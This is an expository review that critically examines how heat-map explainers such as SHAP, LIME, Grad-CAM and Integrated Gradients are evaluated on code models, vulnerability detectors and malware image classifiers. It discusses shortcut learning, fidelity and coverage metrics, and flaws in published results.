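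FeatureSHAP divides the input into meaningful pieces, such as the sentences of a description or the top-level statements of a function. It removes different combinations of pieces, runs the model on what is left and measures how similar each new output is to the original one. These similarities replace the class score in the Shapley formula. Using pieces instead of tokens keeps the calculation manageable, since 8 pieces have 256 combinations, while 200 tokens have $2^{200}$.

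To test it, Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant piece at a random position. The piece was a nonsense sentence in the easier version, for example about zebras that navigate caves by sonar, and part of another task from the same collection in the harder one. They kept only the cases in which the model's output stayed exactly the same, and recorded the share of the credit that went to the inserted piece.

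| Average share of credit for the inserted piece, over four models and two tasks | Nonsense sentence | Piece of another task |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureSHAP | 0.010 to 0.049 | 0.009 to 0.035 |
| Random scores | 0.161 to 0.194 | 0.146 to 0.190 |
| GPT-5 mini, asked to assign scores | not tested | 0.014 to 0.031 |

For every model and task, FeatureSHAP gave the inserted piece no credit in at least half of the cases. The models were GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial model, and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder.

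Even a simple explainer could pass this test. The output is the same with and without the inserted piece, so an explainer that just deletes one piece at a time would always give that piece a score of exactly 0. FeatureSHAP's occasional positive scores may be correct, because an inserted sentence can affect the output once other pieces are missing. GPT-5 mini did almost as well by reading the task and the output, without any experiments on the model it was explaining. It could recognise the odd piece out as a person would, so an explainer can do well on this test with scores that are plausible but not faithful.

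The test also detects only one kind of error, which is giving credit to an inserted piece that doesn't affect the output. An explainer that gave all the credit to the first line of every input would nearly always pass. Checking whether FeatureSHAP finds what does matter would require inserting something that changes the output. Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 people from their academic network, who found the highlighting meaningful and helpful, but the respondents had no independent knowledge of what the models had used.

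### Shortcuts that maps helped to find

Heat maps have also exposed shortcuts that nobody planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, a classifier that recognised horses by a line of text. Many of the horse pictures in its training data, a public collection of photographs, carried a small tag naming their source. Layer-wise relevance propagation put high scores on the corner with the tag instead of on the horse.

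Lapuschkin and colleagues used a program to cluster similar maps, so that a person had to look at only a few from each cluster instead of thousands. The maps that highlighted the tag formed their own cluster. The researchers then confirmed the finding by editing photographs. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier's answer changed to "horse". These edits provide the same kind of evidence as a spurious score, and they would have been convincing without any map.

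*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examines networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted text markers and the edges of the images as well as the lungs. The networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, which shows that they relied on something peculiar to their training images, but not that it was the markers. DeGrave and colleagues also trained image generators to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones. The generators altered the markers too, which is consistent with the maps.

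In another famous case of a planted shortcut, the researchers who invented LIME deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked the training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow, then used LIME to show that the classifier relied on the snow behind the wolves.

### Whether planted shortcuts resemble natural ones

Planted shortcuts may be too artificial to show how explainers perform in practice. A planted shortcut usually has sharp edges, sits in one place and always goes with a single class, while natural shortcuts can be weaker and more diffuse. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which may leave traces all over an image. In Zhou and colleagues' design the mark is the only clue, but a real network will often combine a shortcut with genuine signs of disease, and then nobody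 knows how much each contributes to the prediction.

Most of these differences make planted shortcuts easier to find than natural ones. An explainer that misses a blurred background in a network that depends on it heavily is unlikely to find a faint trace of a scanner. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the explainers' successes than on their failures. It also has exceptions. The tag on the horse photographs was small, sharp and visible, much like the "MGH" tag, and explainers found both.

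Researchers can't tell from published discoveries how often heat maps find real shortcuts, because a shortcut that the maps missed stays unknown unless something else reveals it, such as poor results at a new hospital. When researchers plant the shortcuts themselves, they can count the misses.

A more serious limit is that all the planted-shortcut experiments on images described here, including Bacha and George's in 2025, used convolutional networks. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to other kinds of data, so applying them to a transformer that reads source code is an extrapolation.

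### Confirming, finding and ruling out

Someone who already suspects that a network relies on a tag hardly needs a heat map, because running the network with and without the tag tests this directly, as Zhou and colleagues also point out. A map can support the suspicion if it is made from a tagged image and for the class that goes with the tag. It is weaker evidence than the direct test, though, because maps can also assign high scores to tags that a normal network ignores.

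Heat maps would be most valuable for finding a shortcut that nobody has thought of. For that, the mark has to be present in the images that someone inspects, the explainer has to highlight it, and the person has to realise what it means. The first condition alone can fail easily. If a mark appears in 1 per cent of the images and an engineer looks at 50 maps chosen at random, the chance of seeing it even once is

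$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39.$$

Clustering improves these odds because a program can process every image in the collection. It works best for a mark that always appears in the same place, like the tag on the horse photographs, and less well for one whose position varies or that has no clear outline.

Ruling out shortcuts is much harder. If an engineer inspects 300 random maps and finds nothing suspicious, she can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that visible shortcuts affect fewer than about 1 per cent of such images, and even that assumes a perfect explainer and an engineer who misses nothing. With the explainers tested here, a clean set of maps supports a weaker conclusion. Clean maps also give no evidence about shortcuts that rely on marks absent from the inspected images, as the red square was absent from Bacha and George's test photographs.

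## Heat maps on source-code vulnerability detectors

Ordinary source code has no planted answer to check a heat map against, so researchers who explain vulnerability detectors compare explainers with one another, run removal tests, or check whether the highlighted lines are the ones recorded as flawed. The highlighted lines usually miss the recorded ones. This may be because the explainer misrepresented the detector, the detector used something other than the flaw, or the record names the wrong lines. Studies often settle on one of these causes without ruling out the others.

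### Six explainers, one buffer overflow

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, rebuilt four security systems and ran six explainers on each. One system was VulDeePecker, which analyzes slices of code around library calls. The other three detect malware. Drebin+ uses an Android app's permissions and similar features, Mimicus+ uses 135 properties of a PDF file, and DAMD uses an Android app's instructions. The explainers were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), LIME, SHAP and LEMNA. LEMNA was designed for security and is similar to LIME, but fits several weighted sums instead of one.

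"Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security" tests whether the choice of explainer matters by comparing the ten highest-scored features from each pair of explainers, or the top 50 for DAMD. The lists differed considerably, and on VulDeePecker every explainer produced a different top ten. VulDeePecker reads only 50 tokens at a time, so two random lists of ten would share two tokens on average, and an overlap of 0.2 would mean no agreement beyond chance.

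Some of the disagreement between explanation methods comes from random sampling, which LIME, LEMNA and SHAP rely on. When Warnecke and colleagues ran each of these three repeatedly on the same VulDeePecker inputs, the ten highest-ranked features overlapped by only 42 to 45 per cent between runs. A method whose rankings vary this much is unlikely to match another method's. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP gave the same scores every time, so random sampling can't explain why those three differ from one another.

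One of the examples is a buffer overflow, shown here without a few lines that only end the strings:

```c
data = new wchar_t[50];
wchar_t source[100];
wmemset(source, L'C', 100-1);
memmove(data, source, 100*sizeof(wchar_t));
```

The call to `wmemset` fills `source` with the letter C, and `memmove` then copies 100 characters into a space for 50. Integrated Gradients highlights `wmemset`, while LIME highlights `memmove` and counts `wmemset` as evidence against a vulnerability. A programmer would find LIME's map more plausible because the overflow happens in the copy, but that doesn't show that the detector relies on `memmove`.

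Neither heat map can be evidence that VulDeePecker recognised this overflow, whichever call it relied on. The preprocessing replaces numbers with generic names, and the printed token sequence uses `INT0` for both 50 and 100, so the network's correct answer can't come from comparing the two sizes. If `data` had room for 100 characters, the code would be safe, but the network would receive the same tokens and give the same verdict.

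Warnecke and colleagues suggest a removal test to decide between such maps. They deleted the highest-scored features in turn and summarised how much of the original class's score remained. Lower numbers are better:

| | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradient | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.446 | 0.474 | 0.472 | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.891 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.565 |
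| DAMD | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.574 | 0.625 | 0.856 | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.869 |

Integrated Gradients does best on the three malware detectors. On VulDeePecker it ties with LIME, so the test doesn't show which explainer is better on the system where they disagree about `wmemset`. These results are averages, and one of the two maps may still be much better for that function. The table also has no results for random deletions, which would show how much of each fall comes from damage to the input.

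The paper recommends Integrated Gradients and LRP, partly because they are repeatable and fast and give high scores to few features. It also reports that the maps for VulDeePecker highlight many semicolons, brackets and equals signs, and suggests that the detector may have overfitted to peculiarities of its training examples. This is plausible, but neighbouring tokens mostly had the same colour in the Integrated Gradients map, so some of the brackets may have high scores because of the words beside them.

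### When random scores win

Random scores are a useful check, and Ganz, Härterich and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery*, included them. They tested twelve explainers on three detectors that read program graphs: Devign, ReVeal, and BGNN4VD, which they trained on Java code. Nine of the explainers were general methods. The other three were designed for graphs:

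- GNNExplainer searches for a small set of edges that preserves the prediction.
- PGExplainer trains a second network to pick such edges.
- Graph-LRP scores whole paths through the graph.

The researchers removed a growing share of the highest-scored nodes and measured how far the detector's performance fell. Higher numbers are better here:

| | Devign | ReVeal | BGNN4VD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
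| Integrated Gradients | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

On ReVeal, random scores beat eleven of the twelve explainers. The exception, CAM, tied for last place on BGNN4VD. The results on Devign are not very informative, because the model was right only 56 per cent of the time and its performance had little room to fall.

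Measuring the drop in accuracy may be part of the problem on ReVeal. The detector's accuracy was 84.7 per cent, and its precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) and recall (the share of vulnerable functions that it flags) were both about 58 per cent. These figures imply that about 18 per cent of the test functions were vulnerable. Suppose an explainer found everything that makes ReVeal flag a function. Removing it would make ReVeal label every function safe, and accuracy would fall by only 3 points, to about 82 per cent. Random removal lowered accuracy far more, so it must also have made the network flag safe functions. A good map of what drives the "vulnerable" verdict could therefore do worse than random scores on this test.

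In another experiment, Ganz and colleagues tried to separate the explainer's faults from the detector's. Several explainers gave most of the credit to the root node, which stands for the whole function and so is no use to a programmer. When the researchers removed the root nodes, accuracy fell by 8 per cent for BGNN4VD, 5 per cent for ReVeal and 0 per cent for Devign. They take this as a hint that the explainers, rather than the detectors, concentrate on the root. That is reasonable for ReVeal, but the 8 per cent fall suggests that BGNN4VD made some use of the root.

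The paper also argues that the graph-specific explainers relate better to what the code means. PGExplainer gave more weight to edges that follow data through the program, while SmoothGrad, which did best in the removal test on BGNN4VD, gave more weight to edges that only record how the code is nested. This argument assumes, as the paper acknowledges, that the detectors have learned to identify vulnerabilities correctly. If BGNN4VD ignores data flow, SmoothGrad's map is the more faithful account of what it learned.

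### A crash as the answer key

In a later study, Ganz, Rall and colleagues, in *Hunting for Truth*, looked for an answer key outside the detector. Their running example is a function in Libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files, that joins two strings. A helper function counts the characters of the existing string. If the string is long enough, the count overflows and becomes negative, the function reserves too little memory, and a `memcpy` call writes past the end. ReVeal flags the code, and three explainers give three different reasons:

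- SmoothGrad highlights the line that increments the count and the line that returns it.
- Grad-CAM highlights the line that stores the count, and a line after the crash.
- GNNExplainer highlights the line that reserves the memory.

The official patch can't show whether a heat map highlights the right lines, because it only adds a check for a negative count, and no map of the vulnerable version could highlight lines that aren't in it. Ganz and colleagues instead use a fuzzer, a program that runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs until something crashes, and steer it towards the highlighted lines. A debugger then records how many of those lines ran before the crash, and how many statements lie between them and the point of failure.

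They applied this to 142 vulnerable versions of three open-source programs, taking the ten highest-scored lines of each function. Graph-specific explainers performed better than the others, contrary to the earlier rankings by Warnecke and colleagues and by some of the same researchers in 2021.

A crash is good evidence of where a program fails, probably better than a patch, but it is not evidence of what the detector used. When Ganz and colleagues removed SmoothGrad's two lines from the Libxml2 example, ReVeal stopped flagging the code, but it still flagged the code when they removed GNNExplainer's line. They consider this result misleading because GNNExplainer's line is closer to the crash. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to repair the function. But distance to the crash doesn't depend on ReVeal's output, so only the removal test bears on what ReVeal has learned, and it favours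 SmoothGrad.

The crash measures would give a high score to any tool that points near real flaws, even one with no access to the detector. The study includes two such tools for comparison, Cppcheck and Flawfinder, which use fixed rules to look for risky code. Its result that graph-specific explainers are more accurate should therefore be read as a result about finding bugs.

### Triggering lines and fixing lines

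In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured both what the output depends on and where the flaw is, using the same detectors. They tested ten explainers, five on graph detectors (DeepWuKong, IVDetect, ReVeal and Devign) and five on detectors that read tokens in order (VulDeePecker, SySeVR and TokenLSTM). The functions came from SARD, a public collection of test programs with marked flaws, and BigVul, which contains functions from real open-source projects before and after security patches. They explained only the vulnerable functions that a detector had correctly flagged.

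Fidelity is the average fall in the detector's score after removing the one, three, five or seven highest-scored tokens or nodes. To compare the maps with the flaws, they used coverage. If $s^e$ is the set of tokens or nodes that the explainer chose and $s^v$ the set that belongs to the recorded lines, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|s^e \cap s^v|}{|s^v|}.$$

They calculated it separately for triggering lines, where the failure happens, and fixing lines, which the repair changes. In one SARD function, the triggering line is a `memmove` call that reads 99 characters from an array called `data` that holds only 50. The repair enlarges the array to 100, so the fixing lines are the allocation and the two lines after it that repeat its size. The `memmove` line is identical in both versions. Training on many such pairs does little to make a detector rely on that line, as Cheng and colleagues point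 out, and more to make it rely on the allocation.

The results for SySeVR, with the seven highest-scored tokens, are typical of the token-based detectors:

| | Fidelity, SARD | Fixing-line coverage, SARD | Fidelity, BigVul | Fixing-line coverage, BigVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| LRP | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Gradient times input | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
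| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Random tokens | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Highest possible | | 0.86 | | 0.28 |

The highest possible coverage is below 1 because the fixing lines often contain more than seven tokens.

Removing the tokens that LIME selected lowered SySeVR's score by 0.86 on SARD, while removing random tokens lowered it by 0.13. The output clearly depends on the tokens the explainers selected, even allowing for the fact that a function with missing tokens is unlike the training data. Yet these tokens covered hardly more of the fixing lines than random tokens did, and on BigVul they covered no more. Both results make sense if SySeVR mostly relies on tokens outside the fixing lines. DeepLIFT had the lowest fidelity on SARD but the highest coverage.

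Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for evaluating explainers of vulnerability detectors because it doesn't correlate with coverage. But fidelity measures how well an explanation reflects the detector's behavior, while coverage measures how much of the flaw it captures, so the two should agree only if the detector relies on the flaw. Cheng and colleagues themselves argue that these detectors often don't. In that case, a good explainer should have high fidelity and low coverage, as LIME does in their study.

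The record of vulnerable lines is more likely to be at fault on BigVul than on SARD, where the programs come with their flaws marked and most flaws have a standard repair. For BigVul, the researchers counted the lines that a patch deleted, together with lines connected to them by data or control flow. Patches often include changes unrelated to security, and Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier study that found label error rates of 20 to 71 per cent in real-world collections of vulnerable code.

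One of the paper's main examples, GNNExplainer applied to IVDetect, pairs high fidelity with poor coverage. On SARD, fidelity was between 74 and 92 per cent, while coverage ranged from 7 to 64 per cent for triggering lines and from 18 to 66 per cent for fixing lines. The lowest coverage figures probably come from maps that show just one node. In a smaller experiment with the same explainer and detector, coverage of triggering lines rose from 3 per cent with one node to 68 per cent with seven. Because one node can't cover a flaw that spans several, the 7 per cent result is less bad than it seems.

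Fidelity moved the other way in that experiment. Removing one node lowered the score by 0.90, but removing seven lowered it by only 0.57. If every highlighted node added evidence for the verdict, removing more of them would never lower the score by less. Some of the seven may have counted against the verdict, or a single blank node may disturb IVDetect in a way that several do not. Either way, the 0.90 is not a reliable measure of the evidence in that node.

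On the graph detectors, most explainers covered triggering lines less well than random nodes did. Grad-CAM did best, with about 80 per cent coverage on DeepWuKong. On BigVul, all five explainers covered fixing lines less well than random nodes for ReVeal and Devign. A result below chance means that the maps systematically highlight something else. This could be something the detectors rely on, or something the explainers highlight whatever the detector relies on, such as the root nodes that Ganz and colleagues had noticed.

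### Retraining on matched pairs

If heat maps show what a detector has learned, changing what it learns should change the maps in a predictable way. Cheng and colleagues collected SARD functions whose vulnerable and repaired versions have the same number of lines. The two versions differ mostly in the fixing lines, so a detector trained on these pairs has little else to distinguish them by. They retrained four detectors and kept three (ReVeal, IVDetect and TokenLSTM), on the two types of flaw for which the retrained and original detectors performed about equally well.

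This is how coverage changed for ReVeal, using the seven highest-scored nodes:

| | Fixing lines, before | Fixing lines, after | Triggering lines, before | Triggering lines, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| PGExplainer | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.17 |

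The Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT maps shifted from the triggering lines to the fixing lines. GNNExplainer's maps hardly changed, and PGExplainer's covered less of both sets of lines. The shift is some of the best evidence that maps of code can reflect training, because the researchers predicted its direction beforehand. The maps for both versions of the detector were made from the same functions, so neither the record nor the length of the functions can account for the difference.

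The prediction needs its own check, though, because nobody knows directly whether retraining made ReVeal rely more on the fixing lines. Cheng and colleagues blanked out those lines and measured how far ReVeal's score fell. The fall was 0.179 before retraining and 0.154 after, a slight decrease instead of the expected rise. For the triggering lines, the fall was 0.094 before and 0.040 after. The retrained ReVeal was less sensitive to blanked nodes in general, so the ratio of the two falls may be more informative. The fixing lines had about twice the effect of the triggering lines before retraining and nearly four times the effect after. For IVDetect and TokenLSTM, the effect of the fixing lines itself increased after retraining.

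The paper oversimplifies when it concludes that explainers which search for influential changes to the input, such as GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, don't suit this task, while the others partly capture the detector's reasoning. LIME and SHAP also learn from altered inputs, yet their highlighting moved towards the fixing lines on TokenLSTM. SHAP's coverage rose from 0.21 to 0.34, while DeepLIFT's fell from 0.23 to 0.21.

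To show that detectors respond to irrelevant code, the researchers also blanked out one to three random tokens or nodes at a time, 100 times for each function. Among the changes that flipped the verdict to "safe", they counted the share that touched no triggering or fixing line. This share was between 0.26 and 0.52 for the three detectors before and after retraining, and reached 0.90 for one detector on the full test data. These shares are weaker evidence than they appear, because most random changes to a long function miss the triggering and fixing lines anyway.

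The SARD function with the 50-character array has 12 statements, four of them recorded. A random choice of one, two or three statements misses all four about 45 per cent of the time, averaged over the three sizes. If the recorded lines mattered no more than any others, the share for this function would therefore be about 0.45. A value of 0.47, as for the retrained ReVeal, suggests that the detector gives the recorded lines no extra weight, while 0.26, as for IVDetect before retraining, suggests that it gives them some. The paper does not report a chance level, and without one a high share on long functions means little.

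### Repairs the detectors had never seen

The strongest evidence against the detectors in *Beyond Fidelity* comes from a test that doesn't use heat maps. Cheng and colleagues took 100 correctly flagged functions for each of six types of flaw in SARD and repaired them by hand in unusual ways. In the function with the 50-character array, the standard repair enlarges the array. One of their repairs shrinks the destination instead, and another makes `memmove` copy only 50 characters. All their repairs remove the flaw and use only tokens that already occur in SARD.

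The detectors still flagged between 68 per cent (IVDetect) and 90 per cent (DeepWuKong) of these safe functions, and their accuracy was 55 to 87 percentage points lower than on the standard repairs. They had evidently learned to recognise the usual repair, or something that appears with it, and treated code without it as vulnerable. Because SARD repeats the same repairs so often, a detector can do very well on it without learning anything about array sizes. Reordering the generic variable names alone made DeepWuKong misclassify the example that the paper shows.

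This result also helps in judging the paper's opening examples. In one, a function from the program curl subtracts `cut` from a length when it should subtract `cut + 1`. ReVeal flags the function, but none of five explainers highlights that line, and they disagree about the rest. To tell whether the explainers are at fault, one would first have to run ReVeal on the corrected version. If ReVeal flags that too, the missing `+ 1` was not the reason it flagged the original, and a map that highlighted the line would have been wrong.

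### Line overlap in transformer detectors

Pintore and colleagues studied the same question in three transformers, CodeBERT, CodeT5-Small and LineVul. LineVul is built on CodeBERT and flags suspicious lines by ranking them according to the attention in its first layer. They trained each model on three collections of functions: BigVul, Devign, and PrimeVul, which was designed to exclude duplicates and wrong labels. They then tested all the detectors on BigVul. These transformers are small, with 12 layers each, and Cheng and colleagues left out detectors based on language models, so neither study shows how heat maps behave on detectors built from today's large models.

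The table gives each detector's F1 score and, for three explainers, the overlap between the detector's maps and the recorded lines. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers. LineVul trained on PrimeVul is missing because its F1 was below 0.01.

| Training data | Detector | F1 | Overlap, first-layer attention | Overlap, AttnLRP | Overlap, Integrated Gradients |
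|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.0045 | 0.0107 | 0.0062 |

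LineVul and CodeT5 reach an F1 above 0.9 when trained on BigVul, but the overlap between the lines their heat maps highlight and the lines recorded as vulnerable is only about 0.1. Pintore and colleagues conclude that most correct warnings are based on lines that aren't vulnerable, and suspect that the models rely on shortcuts in the data.

Whether 0.1 is low depends on how they calculate overlap. They rescale the line scores so that each $r_l$ lies between 0 and 1, and let $g_l$ be 1 for a recorded line and 0 for any other. The overlap is then

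$$\frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}.$$

This measure is a fuzzy version of the Jaccard index, which is the size of the intersection of two sets divided by the size of their union. The measure equals 1 only if the recorded lines score 1 and every other line scores 0.

Take a function of 50 lines with one flaw. Suppose that a map gives the flawed line the highest score, 1, and every other line 0.2. A programmer who started with the darkest line would find the flaw at once. The overlap is

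$$\frac{1}{1 + 49 \times 0.2} = \frac{1}{10.8} \approx 0.09.$$

So an overlap near 0.1 can occur whether a map ranks the flaw first every time or ranks it badly.

The overlap expected by chance also depends on the function. Random scores between 0 and 1 give an overlap of about 0.02 for this 50-line function, so 0.09 would be far better than guessing. For a 10-line function with two recorded lines, they give about 0.17, so 0.09 would be worse than guessing. The results table has no row for random maps on the same functions, so the reader can't tell whether 0.09 is better than chance. The average rank of the recorded lines would also have been more informative than the overlap, since it doesn't get worse just because a map spreads faint colour over the rest of the function.

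Several factors unrelated to shortcuts lower the average. A vulnerable function that the detector misses counts as 0, even if its heat map is accurate. Flaws beyond the 510-token cut-off can't receive a score. The recorded lines come from patches, which may change a line other than the one that makes the code dangerous.

The printed formula for attention scores defines a token's score as the total attention it gives to all tokens in the function. That total is 1 for each head by definition, so with CodeBERT's 12 heads, every token would score exactly 12 in every layer, and a line would score 12 times its number of tokens. The published overlaps differ between the first and last layers, so the program must have calculated something else, perhaps the attention each token receives. Even then, adding up the token scores in a line favours long lines.

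CodeT5 trained on Devign has the highest overlap in the table, but its F1 is 0.10. Only about 5 per cent of the test functions are vulnerable, so a program that flagged every function would have about the same F1. This detector may therefore hardly distinguish between vulnerable and safe code. This fits the idea that the overlaps mostly reflect how the maps spread their scores over a typical function, and are weak evidence of what each detector has learned.

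The overlap for CodeBERT trained on PrimeVul is puzzling. An F1 of 0.17 requires a recall of at least 0.09, because precision can't exceed 1. Its first-layer attention maps must therefore have an average overlap below 0.0005 on the vulnerable functions it detected, about a fortieth of what random scores would give on a 50-line function. Even a detector that relied on irrelevant features would give the flawed line some attention by chance. Perhaps nearly all the flaws in those functions lie beyond the cut-off, but an error in the calculation seems at least as likely.

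The F1 scores are better evidence against the detectors than the overlaps are. On the same test functions, CodeT5 scores 0.93 when trained on BigVul, 0.29 when trained on PrimeVul and 0.10 when trained on Devign. Devign's labels explain part of the drop, since Pintore and colleagues cite earlier work that found only 24 per cent of its "vulnerable" labels to be correct. But PrimeVul was an attempt to fix such errors, and it includes BigVul among its sources. A detector that had learned what makes code vulnerable should lose much less when the training data change.

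### Does CodeBERT associate memcpy with danger?

Pintore and colleagues also use a map to suggest that CodeBERT, trained on Devign, may have learned a shortcut by associating `memcpy` with vulnerability. The model correctly flags a BigVul function whose recorded flaw is a `strcpy` call on line 14, but the first-layer attention map gives high scores to five other lines, including a `memcpy` call on line 18. In Devign's 10,018 vulnerable functions, the researchers found `memcpy` 766 times and `strcpy` in only 36 functions.

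These counts don't establish an association between a call and the vulnerable label, because they cover only the vulnerable functions. The rate for `memcpy` is 766 in 10,018, or about 7.6 per cent. If the call is just as common in Devign's safe functions, its presence doesn't help predict the label, and training would not teach the network to treat it as a warning sign. The rarity of `strcpy` is more informative, because a network trained on so few vulnerable functions that contain it has had little chance to learn that it is dangerous.

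The map is also weaker evidence than it looks. Attention scores are the same whichever verdict they are used to explain, so a high score for `memcpy` doesn't show that the call pushed CodeBERT towards "vulnerable". The line may score high only because it is long. This version of CodeBERT also has an F1 of 0.13 on BigVul, only slightly better than flagging every function, so its correct verdict on this function may not depend on any particular line.

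The map also gave some weight to the `strcpy` line. The overlap for this function is 0.3538 / 8.3921, or 0.042. Since the function has one recorded line, the numerator is that line's score, about a third of the maximum. If the map had given line 14 the full score of 1 and the other scores were unchanged, the overlap would still have been only 1 / 8.3921, or 0.12, almost exactly the average for the BigVul-trained detectors.

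The suggestion about `memcpy` could still be right. Counting the `memcpy` calls in Devign's safe functions would show whether there was an association to learn. Running CodeBERT on versions of the function that copy the same bytes without `memcpy` would show whether the model had learned that association.

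## Heat maps over executable files

The heat maps in most studies of malware images are too coarse to show which bytes of an executable a network relied on, because each cell mixes bytes from many places in the file. Researchers have rarely traced highlighted cells back to parts of the program.

### From file to picture

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. A file begins with headers that Windows uses to load the program, followed by sections. The `.text` section usually holds the instructions, and other sections hold data and resources such as icons. Some files also have an overlay, which is extra data after the last section.

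Software draws the file in greyscale, row by row with one pixel per byte, so the headers are always at the top and any overlay is at the bottom. A convolutional network processes the picture as it would a photograph. Its early filters respond to small patterns of neighbouring pixels, later layers combine these over larger areas, and the network outputs one score for each malware family (a group of programs with shared code or origins).

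In the image studies described here, every file is malware and the network only has to name its family. So the maps can show at most what distinguishes one family from another, not malware from ordinary software.

### What one cell covers

Suppose a 65,536-byte file becomes an image of 256 by 256 pixels, and the network's last convolutional layer is a 7 by 7 grid. Each Grad-CAM cell then covers a square about 37 pixels wide, or roughly 1,340 bytes. These bytes come from 37 separate runs in the file, one from each row of pixels, with gaps of about 219 bytes that the other six cells in the same grid row cover. The runs and gaps together span about 9,400 bytes, a seventh of the file.

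A cell's vertical position therefore shows only which seventh of the file it covers. Its horizontal position means very little, because inserting 37 bytes near the start of the file would move everything after them about one cell to the right. A five-byte call instruction makes up less than 0.4 per cent of a cell. The headers commonly take up the first 1,024 bytes, which fill four of the 37 pixel rows in the top cells, so almost 90 per cent of a highlighted top cell is something else.

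Resizing makes it even harder to match a heat-map cell to specific bytes. A 7-by-7 grid usually comes from an input of 224 by 224 pixels, so software has to shrink larger pictures. For a one-megabyte file drawn 1,024 pixels wide, each new pixel stands for about 21 bytes from four or five different rows. Blending them often produces a value that none of those bytes had. Each cell then covers about 21,400 bytes spread over a 150,000-byte stretch of the file, and the 1,024 bytes of headers shrink to a fifth of one pixel row. Some resizing methods skip rows instead of blending them, and could drop the headers altogether. Each value in the last layer also depends on pixels outside its own square, so even these ranges are too narrow.

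### Average maps for each family

Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025), in *Through the Static*, rebuilt six published networks and trained them on three collections. MalImg has 9,339 images from 25 families, and Big2015 has 10,860 files from nine. They assembled the third, VX-Zoo, which has 15 families from 2015 to 2022. The networks' F1 scores on VX-Zoo ranged from 0.898 to 0.955. They made 7-by-7 maps of each file with Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, then averaged the maps over each family. HiResCAM multiplies each cell's activation by that cell's own slope instead of an average slope.

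The heat maps often highlighted different places for different networks. For the AntiFW family, the maps for DenseNet121 and ResNet50 mostly highlighted the top of the picture, but those for EfficientNetB0 did not. For VX-Zoo, the paper reports average SSIM values of 1.3 to 3.3 between the networks' HiResCAM maps. These can't be averages, because SSIM never exceeds 1. If they are totals over the 15 families, the average similarity between two networks' maps was only 0.09 to 0.22. Either the networks identified the same families by different parts of the files, or some of the maps are wrong.

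For three families, the researchers looked up the highlighted areas in the files by hand:

- **Elkern.** The map highlights the headers and an area near the end, which matches the resources section. There they found two strings that identify programs written in the Delphi language, and they suggest using them as part of a signature for the family.
- **Expiro.** The highlighted area is at the end of a section created by UPX, a packer. A packer compresses a program and adds a short routine that restores it when it runs. The area contains repeated `ff` bytes, which the researchers regard as a meaningful signature.
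- **Vtflooder.** The area falls between two sections, just before the list of outside functions that the program uses. They leave this one unexplained.

This work is more informative than the maps alone, but the strings and the `ff` bytes are only a small part of what the highlighted cells cover, so it doesn't show that the network responded to them. Many harmless programs are also written in Delphi.

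*Through the Static* tests the maps by altering the pictures rather than the executables. Brosolo and colleagues blacked out the less highlighted areas and trained a vision transformer on the rest. With the better of two HiResCAM masks, F1 rose from 0.803 to 0.892 on Big2015, from 0.929 to 0.953 on MalImg and from 0.871 to 0.892 on VX-Zoo. Grad-CAM masks helped on Big2015 but not on the other two. The researchers take the improvement as confirmation that the original networks focused on critical regions. However, the masks differ between families, so a mask's shape may itself reveal the family, a problem Rong and colleagues found when classifying photographs. Masks of the same size in random places would have been a useful comparison.

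### Maps of packed files

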